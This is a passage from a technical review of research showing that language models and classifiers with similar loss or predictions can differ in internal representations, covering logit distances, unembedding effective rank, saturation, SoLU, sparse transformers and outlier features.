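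The theorem shows that two models can have nearly equal predictions and unlike representations, but it doesn't show that training produces such pairs. The construction needs models that become more confident as their unembedding vectors get longer, and training settings such as weight decay discourage very long vectors. Gradient descent may also be more likely to produce some representations than others. Only experiments can show how often trained models differ in this way.

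### Distances that do limit the difference

KL divergence does not constrain the final states because it gives almost no weight to unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore also proposes a distance that takes unlikely labels into account. For each label, it scales the two models' log-probabilities by how much they vary across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the scaled values varies. It repeats the calculation with inputs and labels exchanged, and the distance is essentially the largest resulting value. In the simulation where the KL divergence fell to 0.0001 nats, this distance stayed at about 1.32.

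If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the models' dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match under a restricted kind of linear map. This bound is weak in high dimensions. Dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of a small GPT-2.

A simpler distance followed in 2026. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each model's logits so that they average to zero, and then compare them directly:

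$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\text{average over inputs of }\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $u(x)$ is the list of logits for all the labels. A token with a probability of one in a trillion counts as much toward the distance as the most likely token. In the four-label example, the distance is $\sqrt{2}\,\rho$, so it rises from 4.2 to 17.0 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

A small logit distance guarantees similar final states:

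$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the $M$ directions they use. With two dimensions, a squared distance of 0.4 and a weakest variance of 4, the correlation must be at least 0.95. If the weakest variance is only 0.4, the guarantee drops to 0.5. A model with a low effective rank has many weak directions, so its logits would have to match another model's very closely for the bound to be useful.

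Could a small KL divergence guarantee a small logit distance after all? It can if no label's probability ever falls below some floor $\tau$. The squared logit distance is then at most

$$\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{KL}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,257, and the factor in front of the divergence is at least 24 million. The 2026 paper concludes that the bound is too weak to help in practice and proves that the dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved much.

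The choice of distance matters in practice for distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on artificial bird images to recognise 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They then trained students to match the teachers' class predictions, using either KL divergence or logit distance, and tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from the students' final states.

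| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would score about 3 per cent on the attributes. The KL student was slightly better than its teacher at naming birds, but almost all the linearly readable information about the birds' attributes was gone. Someone who developed a probe on the teacher could not assume that any similar probe would work on the student.

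This does not quite demonstrate the theorem, because the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher. The representations of the student trained on KL divergence may have differed partly because its predictions were further from the teacher's. Nielsen and colleagues report this complication for the birds and for a synthetic dataset, but not for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the students' mean canonical correlation with the teacher was about 0.52 after training on KL divergence and 0.77 after training on either logit distance, and their accuracy was 48 and 49 per cent.

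If a teacher's logits for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student trained to match them learns the noise. The 2026 paper leaves distillation of language models to future work.

### Differences between trained networks

In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces rearrangements like the one in the proof. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and gave the models only two dimensions for their final states. Images of each class formed a cluster. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, stayed neighbours across training runs, but other neighbours changed. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in another.

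These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.13 nats, nearly as large as the loss. The pair therefore illustrates only the weaker claim that models with nearly equal loss can have different representations, because their predictions also differed.

This kind of difference is also especially likely in two dimensions. Ten clusters around a circle have to be in some order, and a linear map can't produce most reorderings. In nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and then a rotation or reflection can produce any reordering. A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so it can't avoid the problem entirely, but its representations are much less constrained than those of these classifiers.

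In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks were more similar to one another. They drew random points on a plane and labelled each by its direction from the centre. Each label covered two opposite slices of the circle. They used 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels and trained networks with three hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, with 20 random seeds for each width. They kept the networks that reached 90 per cent accuracy, which with six labels included 16 of the 20 narrowest and all 20 of the widest. As width increased, the distance between two networks' predictions, by the 2025 measure, fell on average and varied less from pair to pair. The networks' final states also became more similar.

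This suggests that training can favour similar solutions even when the theorem permits different ones. However, all the networks had two-dimensional final states, so the experiment varied the capacity of the earlier layers but not the width of the final representation. The wider networks' predictions were also closer together, so the greater similarity of their representations is not evidence that wide networks have similar representations when predictions are held fixed. The experiment also does not show whether large language models converge in the same way.

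The order of training can also leave a lasting difference. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. After each had learned the remaining digits, both trained on all ten for 10,000 updates, with the same images in the same sequence.

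Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs qualified, and their average CKA over two of the inner layers was 0.86. Despite their similar accuracy, the matched networks gave different answers on 3.06 per cent of images.

The difference remained after more training. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 updates, average CKA went from 0.85 to 0.81, though with so few pairs the decline may be chance. Learning separate digits in each phase does not fully explain the difference either. When Mutlu instead trained networks on upright and rotated versions of all ten digits in opposite orders, all five pairs matched in accuracy, with an average CKA of 0.84.

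Newly trained linear classifiers could still identify the digits about equally well from either network. Their accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points on average with 500 labelled examples per digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. Both networks contained the information, but it was slightly easier to learn from one than from the other.

The experiment is useful because it measures inner layers, which the theorem does not cover, and because the two networks had the same starting weights and final training. It is limited as evidence about loss and geometry because Mutlu matched accuracy, not loss, and because CKA also registers stretching, which linear identifiability permits even between models with identical predictions. Mutlu also did not compare the networks with pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence, so some of the gap may be ordinary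 variation between runs rather than an effect of the learning order.

All these trained networks were small vision models or classifiers of artificial data. Kulkarni and colleagues provide more direct evidence about language. They found small language models that had nearly equal loss but whose unembedding matrices had different effective ranks.

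## One hundred and eight small models: similar loss, different effective rank

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models to test whether the effective rank of a model's unembedding matrix indicates how well the model performs. Earlier studies had linked low rank to poor performance, but they relied on Pythia, a single family of open models, and did not vary the training settings.

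### The models and the measure

The models used the design of OLMo, another open family, and were trained on The Pile. All had six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. They came in six sizes, labelled 4 to 75 million parameters, with widths from 64 to 768. These labels match the listed dimensions only if they include one embedding table, although the paper describes them as non-embedding counts. The layers of the "4M" model have about 0.3 million parameters by the formula $12nd^2$, and one embedding table has 3.2 million.

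The baseline for each size used 8 billion training tokens, batches of 32 sequences, a weight decay of 0.1, and a learning rate chosen with scaling laws from Porian and colleagues. The researchers varied these settings in five groups, giving 18 variants per size. The baseline is counted once in each group, so the 18 variants cover 14 distinct settings.

Effective rank is given here as a percentage of the model's width. The plots use a scale up to 100 without stating a unit, but the value of 80 for the 4M model's unembedding cannot be a number of directions, because that unembedding has at most 64.

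### Similar loss with different ranks, and the reverse

Across all the models, lower loss tended to go with higher effective rank, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But the spread at a given loss was wide:

| Model | Loss | Effective rank, per cent of width | Equivalent number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28M, width 384 | near 5 nats | 40 to 80 | 154 to 307 |
| 4M, width 64 | near 6.5 nats | 10 to 80 | 6 to 51 |

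These figures describe groups of points on a scatter plot, so the losses within each group are close rather than identical.

Models can also have similar effective ranks and very different losses. An unembedding matrix filled with random numbers has nearly equal singular values, so its effective rank is close to 100 per cent before training starts. But an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,304 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. A high effective rank by itself therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

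Stretching the unembedding and shrinking the final hidden states to compensate can greatly change the unembedding's effective rank without changing the loss. If the 28M model's unembedding had 384 perpendicular columns of equal length, making one of them 1,000 times longer would reduce the unembedding's effective rank from 384 to about 9. In the experiment, ordinary training also produced large differences in effective rank at similar loss, but the results do not show how far the models' predictions agreed.

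### How training settings change the rank

| Setting | Values | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in sequences | 32 to 512 | Rises with batch size | Falls, then rises again |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | Rises with weight decay | Smallest models do best with weak decay, larger ones with more |
| Peak learning rate | Baseline, and ten times lower or higher | Changes little | Changes strongly, in a way that depends on size |
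| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | 0, 1 or 10 per cent | Highest at 10 per cent | Worst at 10 per cent |
| Training tokens | 8 to 128 billion | Rises with tokens | Falls with tokens |

The final learning rate is the clearest case of higher rank accompanying higher loss, because the setting that best preserved rank also gave the highest loss. The models with the worst losses had trained with high learning rates that decayed only to 10 per cent of the peak, and they did not have the lowest ranks.

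Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because frequent tokens dominate each update. These tokens repeatedly push many rows of the unembedding in similar directions, while rare tokens contribute only occasional, inconsistent updates. Larger batches average over more tokens, which weakens this effect. Weight decay may raise the rank by stopping any one direction from growing much larger than the others.

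Batch size also changes the number of updates. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 122,000 updates at a batch size of 32, but only 7,600 at 512. Models trained with larger batches might therefore have higher rank partly because their weights stay closer to their random starting values. The runs on more text suggest that something else also contributes. Training on 128 billion tokens at a batch size of 512 also takes about 122,000 updates, and those models had higher ranks than the baseline. However, these runs used both a larger batch size and more training tokens than the baseline, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

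Changes to the architecture or training text generally had less effect on rank. The 28M model had ranks of 73 to 77 per cent with three activation functions. Sharing one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding raised the rank from 74 to 81 per cent, while the loss went from 4.97 to 5.00 nats. Training on C4, another collection of web text, gave a rank of 75 per cent. The reported loss was higher, at 6.64 nats, perhaps because the test text came from The Pile.

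When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for training settings, the correlation between rank and loss shrank to −0.13 in one of their tables and −0.26 in another. Adding effective rank to a regression based on model size, compute and tokens did not improve its predictions of loss. They conclude that good settings produce both low loss and high rank, and that the high rank is a by-product.

The data fit this conclusion but do not prove it. If a larger batch lowered loss by raising the rank, controlling for batch size would also hide that effect. Separating the explanations requires changing the rank directly while keeping the training settings fixed, which the researchers recommend for future work.

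### The dispute over saturation

Small models sometimes get worse late in training, an effect called saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found it in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. These models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and their developers released many checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the 160-million-parameter model scored 73.4 per cent at the end of training, down from 79.6 per cent at its best checkpoint.

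A scaling law fitted to larger Pythia models did not predict the decline. The small models' final losses were on average 8 per cent above the extrapolated curve, and their losses at their best checkpoints were about 4 per cent above it.

The unembedding changed at about the same time as the loss. In small models, its singular values became steadily more equal, and then one suddenly grew much larger than the rest. In models with 160 million parameters or fewer, the final hidden states also became highly anisotropic.

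Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the softmax bottleneck, a limit on what a narrow model can predict. The model's logits form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. Each entry is the dot product of a hidden state and a token's unembedding vector, so the table's rank cannot exceed the model's width. If an accurate table would need a much higher rank, no set of hidden states can give the right probabilities in every context.

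To test how much this limit matters, they froze several trained models and fitted new unembedding matrices of restricted rank. Performance dropped noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also estimated how many dimensions next-token probabilities need by counting which tokens follow each four-token context. Between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions were enough to halve the approximation error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000.

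*Tending Towards Stability* (2024) reported a related pattern throughout the network. Layers whose activations settled later in training had parameters that used a smaller fraction of the available dimensions.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the link between rank and saturation by training a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was the arrangement of the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer. Pythia runs them in parallel on the same hidden state, while the OLMo model runs them in sequence, so its feed-forward block receives the result of attention.

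| Model | Effective rank | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Drops sharply | Rises |
| OLMo-14M, matched training | No collapse | No rise |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batch size 32 | Falls gradually to a low level | No rise |

The matched model avoided both problems, which is consistent with a causal link between them. The last run is evidence against low rank being enough to cause saturation. But that model trained on 8 billion tokens, far fewer than Pythia's 300 billion, and might have become worse with longer training.

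The paper also claims that low rank is not necessary for saturation. None of the three runs supports this, because the only model that saturated also lost rank. The paper suggests that parallel attention may contribute to the problem, and notes that the largest singular value of the unembedding was much larger in Pythia-14M than in the paper's own models. These explanations remain conjectures because there is only one matched pair.

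The two papers conflict less than they seem. Godey and colleagues did not claim that every small model saturates, and they named their reliance on Pythia as the main limitation. Their experiment with restricted matrices also changed ordinary rank, which caps the number of available directions. A matrix with low effective rank may still use every direction, though unequally, and the hidden states can compensate by being larger along the weak ones. It is therefore possible that having too few directions harms a model but using them unequally often does not.

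### What rank adds to loss as a predictor

The models' losses on text unlike the training data, including source code in 100 programming languages, rose almost linearly with their losses on The Pile. Effective rank had no consistent relationship with performance on this text, so measuring it as well as the loss would have helped little in choosing between these models for use on new kinds of text.

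Rank was more useful for predicting the effects of quantization, which stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Among the 4M models, lower rank almost always went with higher loss after quantization. The 4M models trained with low weight decay had good losses before quantization despite extremely low ranks, but much worse losses afterwards. The pattern was similar at 28M, with a few outliers, and inconsistent at 75M.

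A likely reason is that quantization rounds individual weights, while loss depends only on the predictions. If a few directions in a matrix are much larger than the rest, rounding errors that are small relative to them may overwhelm the smaller directions. Two matrices that give identical predictions before rounding can therefore give different predictions afterward.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested fine-tuning on Python code and mathematical web pages, and found that neither rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted performance afterward. Fine-tuning also brought the models' losses on The Pile, their original training text, close together, largely regardless of the loss or rank they had started with. The models with low weight decay, which had the lowest ranks, still tended to do best on The Pile.

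The researchers also measured the effective rank of the final hidden states, which varied much less than that of the unembedding and did not rise and fall with it. Its raw correlation with loss was strong (0.77) but in the opposite direction, so higher rank went with higher loss. After a linear correction for model size and training tokens, the correlation was −0.01. The raw correlation therefore seems to arise mainly because smaller models had higher losses and used a larger share of their few dimensions.

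This measure did help explain fine-tuning loss, though modestly. Adding it to size, compute and tokens increased the share of variation explained by 0.07 for Python and 0.03 for mathematics, while adding the unembedding's rank increased it by approximately zero in both cases.

### Equal pretraining loss, different results on later tasks

An older experiment shows more directly that information missing from the loss can matter for later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they could calculate. They therefore knew the lowest possible loss and could train different models until all were close to it. Most of the models learned to fill in a masked token rather than predict the next one.

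One of the languages came from a randomly generated grammar, with a minimum loss of 3.196 nats. The researchers tested whether a linear classifier could identify grammatical categories at chosen positions in a sentence's structure, given only the model's hidden states:

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
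| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Adversarial training added an objective designed to harm performance on the later tasks without changing the pretraining loss. Both transformers had the same architecture, and their predictions were within about 0.01 nats of the true probabilities by average KL divergence. This is close to the situation in Nielsen and colleagues' theorem, where models with nearly equal predictions can have different representations. The lookup table, which used the true probabilities as its representation, had a perfect loss but the least linearly accessible information about grammar.

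At about the same loss, larger models were more accurate by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three artificial languages. Accuracy also continued to improve with further training after the pretraining loss had stopped falling.

Liu, Xie and colleagues found that flatness correlated with these differences. A model is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights raise the loss only slightly. They measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, as the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. On another grammar task, the ordinary transformer had a sharpness of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 per cent, while the adversarial one had 19.3 and 50.2 per cent. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness of training on small batches moves a model towards flatter minima even after it has reached the lowest possible loss.

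The adversarial model was built to do badly, and real language models are far from the minimum loss on natural text. The experiment therefore shows that models with equal loss can differ in useful ways, but not how large those differences are in practice. Tay and colleagues' three architectures with a loss of 1.61 nats are evidence that the differences can be large on more realistic text, though the architectures differed in design as well as in training.

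Fine-tuning can also erase differences in loss. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, to compare models with substantially different pretraining losses. Most of the differences disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all of each model's weights.

### How far the results extend to larger models

The largest model in the main study had 75 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla. The models' losses were also high for their size. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 3.6 nats for a model with 28 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with nearly 5 in this study. The comparison is rough because the text and tokenizer differ, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating these models as miniature versions of well-trained ones.

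The link between rank and loss may also become stronger with size:

| Model | Width | Correlation between rank and loss | After controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 64 | −0.66 | 0.02 |
| 8M | 128 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| 16M | 256 | −0.66 | −0.24 |
| 28M | 384 | −0.61 | −0.23 |
| 40M | 512 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| 75M | 768 | −0.62 | −0.48 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report that only the last figure in the right-hand column is statistically significant, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions from 18 models per size. They suggest that their larger batches were too large for the small models, which kept high ranks while their losses got worse. The larger models were closer to their best batch size, so high rank and low loss coincided more often. If so, the weak relationship in the smallest models is partly due to the study's choice of settings.

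Training settings affect more than the loss in larger models too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which includes models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, reports that stronger weight decay can improve results after fine-tuning even when it worsens pretraining loss. Stronger weight decay also lowered the rank of the attention matrices, whereas in the smaller OLMo models it raised the rank of the unembedding. A claim that weight decay raises or lowers a model's rank is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the matrix.

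The width of the unembedding may also remain a constraint in larger models, even if the unembedding uses its directions evenly. During training, the error at the output has one component per vocabulary token, and the unembedding compresses it to the model's width before it reaches the layers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports that this compression significantly slowed learning in models with 2 billion parameters.

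## Architecture changes that alter internal structure at similar loss

Kulkarni and colleagues mostly varied training settings and kept one basic architecture. Other researchers have changed the architecture or the optimiser, then examined both the network's performance and its internal structure. Several wanted networks that are easier to interpret or compress, so they tried to change the structure while holding the loss steady.

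### Softmax linear units

A feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies an activation function to the neurons and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the update for the hidden state. Unlike hidden states, neurons generally can't be rotated without changing the predictions, because the activation function treats each neuron separately. Individual neurons are therefore a natural place to look for features.

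Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, since a layer with more features than neurons has to spread some features over neurons that other features also use. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to discourage this sharing with a new activation function.

The usual function, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's input $x$ by roughly $\text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, takes its factors from a softmax over the whole layer:

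$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The factors add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron shrinks the output of the others. Suppose that a layer has eight neurons and that a feature arrives as a vector of length 4, either on one neuron or spread over four:

| Input | Length after GeLU | Length after SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 on one neuron, 0 on the other seven | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 on each of four neurons, 0 on the other four | 3.9 | 0.9 |

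GeLU passes a feature on almost unchanged whether one neuron represents it or it is spread evenly across four. SoLU leaves the spread-out version with about a quarter of the strength of the single-neuron version, so a network loses less of the signal if it gives an important feature its own neuron.

By itself, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, that means a loss about 3 to 5 per cent higher. Elhage and colleagues removed the penalty by adding a normalisation step after the activation function. They trained SoLU and ordinary models in pairs, with 1 to 64 layers and up to about 50 billion parameters. Losses ranged from 1.6 to 3 nats, and most pairs differed by no more than about 0.01 nats. Scores on other tasks were similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary ones at trivia.

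To compare interpretability, a few of the researchers rated 60 random neurons from each of ten models without knowing which design a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

| Models | Interpretable neurons, ordinary design | Interpretable neurons, SoLU |
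|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The difference in the largest pair is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The four smaller pairs together include 240 neurons per design, and a gap of 25 percentage points is far too large to be chance in a sample that size. Part of the gap may come from the extra normalisation step, because a 16-layer model with that step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs.

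### Features that SoLU may hide

The normalisation step that repaired the loss also weakens the case for SoLU. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, and normalisation cancels any factor that all the neurons share. Therefore

$$\text{LN}\big(x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)\big) = \text{LN}\big(x \cdot e^{x}\big)$$

The shared denominator shrinks the activations that the raters looked at, but normalisation undoes this before the rest of the network receives them. In the eight-neuron example, both versions of the feature have a length of 2.8 after normalisation, so the spread-out version is no longer weaker. Some pressure to put a feature in a single neuron remains, because the exponential still favours large inputs over small ones.

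Elhage and colleagues suspect that some features in SoLU models have their own neurons and produce large activations, while others are spread over many neurons and produce small ones. The normalisation step enlarges the small activations when no large ones are present. One of the researchers examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Many more of the weak activations were for unrelated text after normalisation than before it. He did not sort the examples blind, but the effect was large.

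The raters looked at activations before normalisation, where a neuron's meaning was clearest. The same model would have been harder to interpret from activations after normalisation, although its loss would be the same. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many neurons, especially in early layers, that they had not understood in ordinary models.

In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they now think their measure is probably a poor guide for designing networks whose neurons each have one meaning, because a neuron's strongest activations can share one theme even if its weaker ones do not. The experiment therefore shows that a design change can make strong activations much easier to interpret with almost no increase in loss, but not that the SoLU models had less superposition overall.

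### Transformers with very few weights

A more drastic approach is to remove most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at various points in each layer.

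To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the correct answer. They call this part a circuit, and it consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and the non-zero weights between them, called edges. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average value.

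The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of comparable pretraining loss. Part of this gap may come from counting edges, because almost every possible connection in a dense model is an edge, so a dense circuit would have more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. But in a separate check, removing only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task, so the rest of the model could not adequately replace them.

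The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two brackets at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar capability, so the two kinds of model may solve the task in a similar way even though their circuits differ greatly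 in size.

Two models with the same loss can have very different circuits, but sparse models, whose circuits are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. By Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, using that much more compute on a dense model would reduce its loss by 21 to 29 per cent, though the law was fitted to web text and can only be a rough guide for code. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones. They had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

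Among the sparse models, lower loss did not reliably mean smaller, simpler circuits either. Making a model sparser at the same total size raised the loss and shrank the circuits. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights lowered the loss and also shrank the circuits. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of individual non-zero weights have understandable roles in sparse transformers but not in dense ones. The study used one of Gao and colleagues' coding models, Pythia-70m, and two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense. The story models make the cleaner comparison because Pythia and the coding model differ in training text as well as sparsity.

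Interpreting dense models that already exist would be more useful. Gao and colleagues began to do this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single mark where the text called for a double one. This suggests that the dense model had represented the same distinction in a less readable form. However, the researchers tried the method on only two tasks and describe the results as preliminary.

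### Wide and deep image classifiers

Kaplan and colleagues' shape test did not examine the models' internal structure. The closest comparable study that did, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), used image classifiers and compared accuracy rather than loss. The classifiers were residual networks (ResNets), whose blocks add updates to a running representation, as transformer layers do. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network of depth 56 and standard width reached 94.2 per cent accuracy, and one of depth 14 and double width reached 94.1 per cent.

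Nguyen and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of layers in each network and plotted the scores as a similarity map. Maps of small networks had a fine checkerboard pattern. In maps of much wider or deeper networks, they found a large square, which they call block structure. It meant that many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation.

Block structure depended on a network's size relative to its training set. When the researchers trained on fewer images, it appeared in narrower networks that had lacked it with more images. Compute-optimal language models train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so it isn't clear that they would have the same structure.

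Inside a block, most of the variation between images lay along a single direction, which the layers passed on largely unchanged. Removing that direction from the representations almost eliminated the block from the map. The formula for CKA helps to explain why:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along a layer's $i$-th principal direction, $u_i$ is the vector of the images' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1, and primes mark the other layer. Because CKA multiplies the two layers' variances, a dominant direction affects it far more than its share of the variance would suggest. Suppose that in each layer one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and ten others have 1 per cent each. CKA is then 0.999 if only the dominant direction matches between the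 layers, and 0.001 if only the other ten match.

Layers outside the blocks were fairly similar across random seeds, and also between wide and deep networks of matched accuracy when compared at about the same relative depth. Layers inside the blocks were very different from one network to another, even when only the random seed had changed. By the arithmetic above, a difference in the dominant direction would be enough to produce such low scores, so the scores may understate how similar the rest of the representation was.

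That dominant direction also seems to have contributed little to the networks' accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that the classifiers' accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer within a block. They also deleted several of these layers with little effect on the network's accuracy.

Wide and deep networks also differed in their predictions. The researchers trained 100 networks of depth 62 and standard width, and 100 of depth 14 and double width. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the images they tended to get wrong differed more than they did between two groups of the same design.

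On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, wide and deep networks differed statistically significantly in accuracy on 419 classes. Chance alone would produce about 50 at the paper's threshold. The differences were small, however. Wide networks were more accurate on buildings and landscapes (74.9 per cent, compared with 74.6 for deep networks), and deep networks were more accurate on consumer goods (72.4 per cent, compared with 72.1). Both scored 81.6 per cent on dogs.

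These experiments show that networks of different shapes with the same average accuracy may have similar or dissimilar layers, depending on the layer and on how large the network is relative to its data. Because the networks' predictions differed, the experiments cannot show how much width and depth change the representations of models that make the same predictions.

### Outlier features

Some transformers have a few hidden-state coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied these outlier features in *LLM.int8()* because they make models hard to quantize. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25 per cent of the layers and at least 6 per cent of the token positions.

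A simple way to store numbers in 8 bits is to divide the range up to the largest magnitude into 127 equal steps. If the largest value is 60, each step is 0.47, and anything smaller than 0.24 becomes zero. If the largest value is 6, each step is ten times smaller. One outlier can therefore erase much of the information in the other coordinates. This method raised the loss of a 13-billion-parameter model from 2.52 nats to 2.95. The loss of a model half the size rose only from 2.59 to 2.68, so after quantization the smaller model had the lower loss.

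In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues found about 150,000 outlying values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised the loss by 1.9 to 2.4 nats, compared with about 0.001 for seven random coordinates. They kept the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and stored the rest in 8, which left the 13-billion-parameter model's loss unchanged.

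In the best-known result, outliers affected 65 per cent of layers and 35 per cent of token positions in a model with 6 billion parameters, but every layer and 75 per cent of positions in one with 6.7 billion. The change looks sudden when plotted against size, but it was gradual when the researchers plotted the same data against perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Across the ten models they studied, the number of outlier features always increased as perplexity fell, but did not always increase with size. They concluded that the change depended on perplexity rather than on size alone.

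If that held for transformers in general, a developer could use a loss forecast to predict one aspect of a model's internal structure. However, the ten models came from three developers. The 6-billion-parameter model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model was from Meta, so the models on either side of the jump differ in training as well as size. The study also did not vary any design or training choice while holding the loss fixed.

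### Training choices without a sudden change

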